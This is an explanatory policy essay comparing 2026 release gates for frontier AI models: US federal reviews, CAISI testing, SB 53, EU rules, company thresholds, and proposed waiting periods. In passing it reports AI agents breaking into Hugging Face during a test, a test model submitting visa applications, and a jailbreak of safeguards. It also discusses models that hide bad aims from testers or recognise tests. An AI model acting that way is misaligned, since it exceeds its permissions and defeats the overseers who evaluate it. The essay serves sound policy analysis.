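A company can't run a small pilot of published weights, because anyone who downloads them can post them for everyone. It can offer the model on its own computers first and publish the weights later. Until then it can still withdraw the model, but it learns little about what people will do once they can remove the safeguards. The regulator would therefore have to decide whether tests on modified copies justify a permanent release.

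## Judging the release gates proposed and used for frontier AI

No US law requires a company to get approval before it releases a frontier AI model. But in June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to take two models off the market and asked OpenAI to limit the release of one of its own. Most existing gates are voluntary, and officials keep some of the tests secret, so users can seldom find out what a model had to pass before its release.

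### The federal review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Under the order, security agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

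The 30 days are a maximum, so a three-day review would comply. Reviewers can't refuse a release, because the order doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or permit. The test covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological virus might go through the review without anyone checking for that. The test also measures only what a model can do, and the order includes no test of the safeguards that should stop the public from using those abilities.

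The agencies had 60 days to work out a voluntary framework for these reviews. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported on 3 August that they had met the deadline, but that officials would not reveal the framework's contents or say when companies would start using it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported a planned exemption for lower-cost open models. These models may be less capable, but nobody can withdraw their weights once people have downloaded them.

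The government's other tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. Companies submit models to it voluntarily, and it can't block a release. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* describes agreements that let CAISI test models with their safeguards removed, including in classified settings. Such a test shows what a model could do for someone who had bypassed the safeguards, but CAISI needs a separate test to measure how hard they are to bypass.

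American companies have also given unreleased models to Britain's AI Security Institute. The Trump administration asked them to stop, then reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). A second tester with its own methods can catch a flaw in the first tester's work, much as a second drug trial with a different design can catch a flaw in the first trial.

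### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos on 24 February 2026, according to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*. In April the company announced that the model was exceptionally good at hacking and held it back from the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had a similar tool. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reported that the European Commission negotiated its own access. Four months after staff first used it, that version of Mythos was still not public.

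Glasswing resembles a pilot. Partners who run the model on their own software can find out how many real weaknesses it detects, which no prepared exercise can show. But their use reveals very little about misuse, because Anthropic picked organisations with good reason to behave well.

On 12 June the Department of Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and the public lost access to them. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) attributes the order to a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Another company had found it and alerted officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had made the model safe.

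The episode showed that a government can get a model withdrawn quickly if it runs on the company's own computers. The evidence for withdrawing this one was weak, because one jailbreak shows that a safeguard can fail, but not that it fails more easily than a competitor's. Sexton points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities and stayed on sale. To justify treating the two differently, officials would have needed the same testers to attack both models for the same length of time.

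Two weeks later OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it began with "a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners" and told officials who the partners were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" because the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the government had cleared a broad launch.

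Suppose 2,000 people used the model during those 12 days and none had a serious incident. By the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as 1.5 per 1,000 users, or 150,000 incidents among 100 million users over the next 12 days. Even that limit assumes that trusted partners are typical users, but the preview leaves out hostile users, who matter most for a model that is good at hacking.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to a licensing regime Congress never authorised. In its account, OpenAI agreed to the preview because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. The timing fits but doesn't prove OpenAI's motive. The think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. In any case, officials were influencing release dates in June, before the agencies had finished the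 framework for reviewing models.

### California and the European Union

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a report before they release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The report must cover the model's catastrophic risks, the developer's evaluations and the role of outside evaluators. The developer still decides whether to release the model. New York will have the same requirements from the start of 2027.

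Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the reasoning behind the law in *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies get the power to check it. The law therefore produces evidence more than it controls releases. This evidence could help regulators set better rules later, but a company that tests for the wrong harms can publish a complete report and release a dangerous model. Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its evaluators and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

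The EU's AI Act comes closer to a supervised trial. Besides requiring member states to set up sandboxes, it lets companies test certain high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, on real people for up to six months, which can be extended by six more. A national authority must first approve the plan. Participants normally have to give informed consent, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Such a test can show a regulator how the system treats actual applicants. But it covers one system with one purpose, so it can't show whether a general-purpose model is safe to release.

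For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act requires evaluations, measures to reduce risk, and cybersecurity. Under the accompanying code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Companies don't need approval before release, though the European Commission can later order them to restrict or withdraw a model. Companies must also report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that OpenAI told the Commission's AI Office about the July break-in at Hugging Face and also disclosed it publicly.

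### The companies' own thresholds

Most leading AI companies have a policy that lists dangerous abilities and what the company will do if a model reaches them. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI tests the ability and, if the model crosses the threshold, tests whether the safeguards are good enough. The company sets the threshold, runs the tests and makes the decision. It can also adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards.

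These tests are better at showing that a model has an ability than at showing that it doesn't. One success in ten attempts proves that the model can do the task. But a model that succeeds a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row. More attempts won't help if the testers don't know how to elicit the model's best performance.

In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of checks it calls for: internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems. A good auditor makes a company's results more believable. But the accord is voluntary, and an auditor who confirms that a company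 followed its procedures hasn't shown that those procedures would detect a dangerous model.

A federal task force has since told AI companies to report and immediately correct any rogue behaviour by their products, according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The instruction came after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the task force was building a system for these reports and had until about mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

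The table sets out the gates as they stand in December 2026.

| Gate | Who tests, and for how long | Harms covered | Who can refuse release | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14409 | Security agencies, up to 30 days | Hacking | The developer only | Early access for trusted partners |
| CAISI agreements | CAISI, about a week in two known cases | Hacking, weapons, unexpected behaviour | The developer only | The developer decides on release |
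| Project Glasswing | Anthropic and chosen partners, for months | Mainly hacking | Anthropic | Partners repair their software |
| GPT-5.6 preview | OpenAI and trusted partners, 12 days | No published list | OpenAI, under government pressure | Broad launch cleared in July |
| SB 53 | The developer, no minimum | Catastrophic risks | The developer only | Incident reports to the state |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | The developer and outside evaluators, usually 20 business days or more under the code | Systemic risks | The developer; the Commission can act later | Incident reports to the AI Office |
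| EU real-world tests | The developer, usually up to 6 months | Harms from one high-risk use | A national authority can refuse the test | Assessment before sale |
| Company thresholds | The developer, as long as it chooses | Mainly biology, hacking and self-improvement | The developer | Extra safeguards |

### Proposals for a stronger gate

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes approval modelled on drug and aircraft regulation for only the largest AI projects. A developer would need approval before a large training run and again before deployment, with monitoring afterwards. The AI Now Institute collected similar ideas in its report on the FDA. Most current gates leave others to prove that a model is unsafe, and both proposals would shift the burden of proof to the developer.

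The approval before training has no equivalent in a phase trial, because the model doesn't exist yet. A regulator would have to judge the model from the developer's plans and from results with smaller or older models, and results for one product are weak evidence about another in its class. That approval is better suited to checking whether the company can contain the model than to predicting how it will behave.

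In June 2026, Anthropic proposed giving the government power to block or reverse deployments that fail a test, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration's control over aircraft. Sexton also wants mandatory vetting before release, with first access for defenders of critical infrastructure, continued testing after release, and a time limit on any decision to block a model.

Sexton considers two ways of organising release decisions. CAISI could make them, which would be simple and give testers easier access to classified information, but would leave the decisions open to White House interference. Or the government could license private auditors, called independent verification organisations. They might be quicker and less political, but AI companies would pay them, giving the auditors a reason to be lenient.

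A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would create such auditors. An auditor who finds an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model, even during development. But Sexton points out that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide whether each model should be released. Someone would have to notice the danger before the Secretary could suspend the model.

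OpenAI's June 2026 proposal would require CAISI to evaluate each model before release but would not let it block the release, according to a line-by-line review by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. Liability for severe harm would give companies a reason to take bad results seriously, but the proposal barely defines that liability.

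A test without a veto is useful only if companies act on it. In the earlier release example, an unsafe product was worth −20, a safe one +1, and 10% of products were unsafe. The trial detected 80% of unsafe products and wrongly failed 10% of safe ones. If companies hold back a share h of the products that fail, the average value is

0.9 × (1 − 0.1h) − 20 × 0.1 × (1 − 0.8h) = −1.1 + 1.51h

This is positive only if h is above about 73%. Companies might well hold back that many if the results were public and the liability was serious. They have much less reason to do so if the results stay confidential and a competitor is about to release a similar model.

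### A wait before internal use

Some recent proposals put the gate earlier, before a company's own staff can use a new model. Amodei (2026) suggested in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research. Anthropic, which Dario Amodei runs, has committed to a 14-day version. That gives ten working days, half the time the European code considers appropriate for most evaluations.

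annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out how a legal minimum might operate. During training, the developer regularly saves versions of the model. It files a hash of each one, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with an auditor. Until a set number of days has passed, starting at ten and perhaps rising to 90, staff may use that version only for safety testing. Training can continue meanwhile, because a rule that stopped it would encourage developers to save fewer versions for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for example to counter a harmful model already in use.

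The fingerprint lets a tester prove which version was tested, so a developer can't quietly substitute a later one. Most of the other gates don't prevent this. But a company could satisfy the fixed 60-day wait by running poor tests, unless someone else set the tests and could extend the wait.

A waiting period may slow AI progress only modestly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a model of AI progress made by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Research slowed only a little because staff kept using the previous AI model, which was nearly as good. This eases some of the worry about lost progress, but it also undercuts Amodei's case that an extra year or two could greatly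 reduce the risk. Both figures depend on a single forecasting model.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require that the public have used a model for at least 90 days before the company uses it to build a successor. The wait would be a large real-world test, in which millions of people might find faults that the company's testers had missed. But it would also give people who want to misuse the model access to it. The rule therefore suits a model whose main danger is a hidden fault better than one that could help someone start an epidemic.

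### Where each gate leaves a gap

The next table compares the gates by the assumptions that connect a good trial to general release. The column on users and scale combines two assumptions, that other users are like those in the trial and that full-scale use is like the trial, because limited real use is the main way to learn about either.

| Gate or proposal | Result is real: who checks it | Harms would show: what it tests | Users and scale: limited real use | Other versions | Mistakes can be undone |
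|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14409 | Government | Capability | Possible, through trusted partners | No public rule | No new power |
| CAISI agreements | Government | Capability, sometimes safeguards | No | Only versions submitted | No power to withdraw |
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic and partners | Capability | Yes, with chosen partners | No fixed rule | Yes, while Anthropic hosts the model |
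| GPT-5.6 preview | OpenAI and government | No published results | Yes, for 12 days | No fixed rule | Yes, while OpenAI hosts the model |
| SB 53 | Mainly the developer | What the developer assesses | No | New report for a new model | No power to withdraw |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Developer, outside evaluators, AI Office | Capability and safeguards | No | Duties continue after release | Commission can order withdrawal |
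| EU real-world tests | National authority supervises | The whole system in one use | Yes | Only the system tested | Decisions must be reversible |
| Company thresholds | The developer | Capability, then safeguards | Sometimes | Developer decides when to retest | Developer decides |
| FDA-style approval | Regulator | Capability and safeguards | Possible, in phases | New approval for major changes | Regulator could withdraw approval |
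| Third Way vetting | CAISI or licensed auditors | Capability and safeguards | Yes, defenders first | Continuous testing | Yes, where possible |
| OpenAI's proposal | CAISI | Severe risks, by methods still to be developed | No | Each new frontier model | Liability after the harm |
| Wait before internal use | Auditor confirms the version | What the developer tests | Only with Patel's condition | Separate wait for each version | Prevents early use, no recall |

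Most of these gates test capability, and fewer test safeguards. Four of the twelve include limited real use, and another four might. Of the four that definitely include it, three rely on chosen partners or defenders, who are unlikely to cause trouble. A capability test is enough to clear a model that can't do much damage. If a model is dangerous in the wrong hands, the decision depends on its safeguards, and a regulator needs to know how long they hold out against skilled attackers.

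The developer could get some of that evidence from trusted partners by asking perhaps half of them to try to make the model misbehave while the rest use it to defend their systems, with the safeguards set exactly as they would be for the public. It could then widen access in stages, with limits fixed beforehand.

### Delay

According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a May draft of the order allowed the federal government up to 90 days to review a model. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order allowed 30.

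If a company replaces a model after six months, a 30-day review takes up about a sixth of its useful life. In the release example, releasing only products that pass would then be worth 0.34 instead of 0.41, which is still far better than the −1.1 from releasing everything untested. Users keep the previous model during the review, so they lose only the improvement. The objection to this delay is stronger for a minor update, where there is less risk to find, and for a model that defenders urgently need. Giving defenders early access addresses the second case without opening the model to everyone.

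A review that takes years would be much harder to defend. Sexton warns that agencies such as the FDA can take that long, while AI companies release new models every few months. A deadline prevents such delays, but if the company may release the model as soon as the deadline passes, it could do so before the review is finished. The law could instead let the regulator extend the deadline once if it publishes its reasons.

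### Favouritism

When tests are secret, a company can't easily prove that officials treated it unfairly. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the large companies had read the federal rules but most open-source developers had not. The government restricted Anthropic's models while it was fighting the company in court over a Pentagon dispute. Sexton doesn't claim that the dispute was the reason, but asks whether officials would have reacted the same way to a jailbreak of GPT-5.5.

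The Center for American Progress argues that without public criteria, officials could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but the order contains nothing that would make such a decision public.

Some secrecy is reasonable. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that detailed hacking tests could help attackers measure and improve their own systems. That is a reason to hide the test questions, but a poor reason to hide who may apply for early access, how long a review takes or how a company can appeal.

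The NSA also sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already handle classified work and don't depend on AI companies for money. The paper also recommends published criteria for trusted partners. The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress grant a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Neither organisation's proposals would require anyone to reveal the tests.

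### Too few testers and too little time

CAISI's entire $15 million budget would pay for fewer than eight trials like the one in Boston that tested whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year.

Outside testers have also had little time. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the published figures with the help of an AI model and spot-checked them. METR had three weeks with GPT-5 in 2025. For Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, CAISI had one week and the British institute had three working days. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of that model because the necessary experiments would have taken too long. Many companies publish no figure, so these cases may not be typical. SecureBio had longer with GPT-6.2 Astra in the autumn, at 15 weekdays, but this was still short of 20.

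The shortage matters most under OpenAI's proposal. Suppose five companies each finish a major model every ten weeks, and CAISI has one team that needs four weeks per model. The companies produce 26 models a year, but the team can test only 13. If companies release the other 13 untested when their deadlines pass, the average value in the release example falls from +0.41 to about −0.35, even if they hold back every model that fails. If CAISI could instead block releases until it finished testing, the queue would grow every year.

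More money would help, but some of the methods don't exist yet and would take time to develop. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or self-improvement, and that OpenAI's proposal leaves CAISI to develop one with the companies it will be testing. The institute also warns against cancelling state laws before the federal tests are ready, since that would leave no working gate. It suggests that a government testing team might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five leading companies to cover.

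### Harm before the gate

A gate at public release does not prevent harm that starts inside the company before then. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that, before anyone outside has access, staff could misuse a model, the model could act against its developer's wishes, and thieves could steal its weights. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. The federal review would not necessarily have prevented the break-in, since it has no rule about how a company may use a model before release.

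AI Futures Notes describes a less obvious problem, which arises when a company uses an unreleased model to build a better one. If the first model has bad aims, it may pass them on to the second. By the time a regulator tests the second model for public release, that model may be capable enough to hide them, and the company may depend on it too heavily to give it up. Delaying only the public release then does nothing about the most dangerous step, using one model to build the next, and widens the gap between what the company has and what everyone else knows about.

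In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, Brinton used METR's data to compare internal and public models from late February to late September 2026, and found that Anthropic's internal models were on average ahead of its public ones. Brinton proposes letting companies use only publicly released models in their own research.

AI Futures Notes accepts that holding a model back probably reduces misuse in the short term, but leaves the longer-term effect uncertain. Limits on public access protect against criminals, but protecting against a faulty model building its successor takes tests and a waiting period before internal use. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, similarly wants safeguards to cover risky uses behind closed doors as well as public releases. SB 53 partly does this by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their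 assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it doesn't stop that use.

### Whether a model is like a drug

Supporters of mandatory approval point out that governments already vet medicines, cars and nuclear technology before the public is exposed to them. The comparison holds in one respect, since in each case the developer knows more than the buyer and gains from an early release. Someone else should therefore look at the evidence first.

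The comparison with drug approval is weaker on what the evidence means, because an AI model keeps changing, people find new uses for it after release, some users look for ways to make it do harm, and it may recognise a test. An unreleased AI model may also help its developer design the next one, whereas a pharmaceutical company can keep an unapproved compound in storage without much risk.

Aircraft may be a better model for some of this, since regulators certify a design, examine later changes to it and can ground a whole fleet after one accident. But aviation regulators can draw on decades of crash investigations and well-understood physics, which AI testers lack.

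Most AI gates also come earlier in the process than drug approval does. A week of testing by experts, followed by release to hundreds of millions of people, resembles approving a drug after laboratory work and a small phase I trial. Drug regulators learned not to do that, because most drugs that look acceptable at that stage never get through phase III. AI companies can run the missing phases faster than drug companies can, because they control who has access and can switch the model off, unless they have published its weights.
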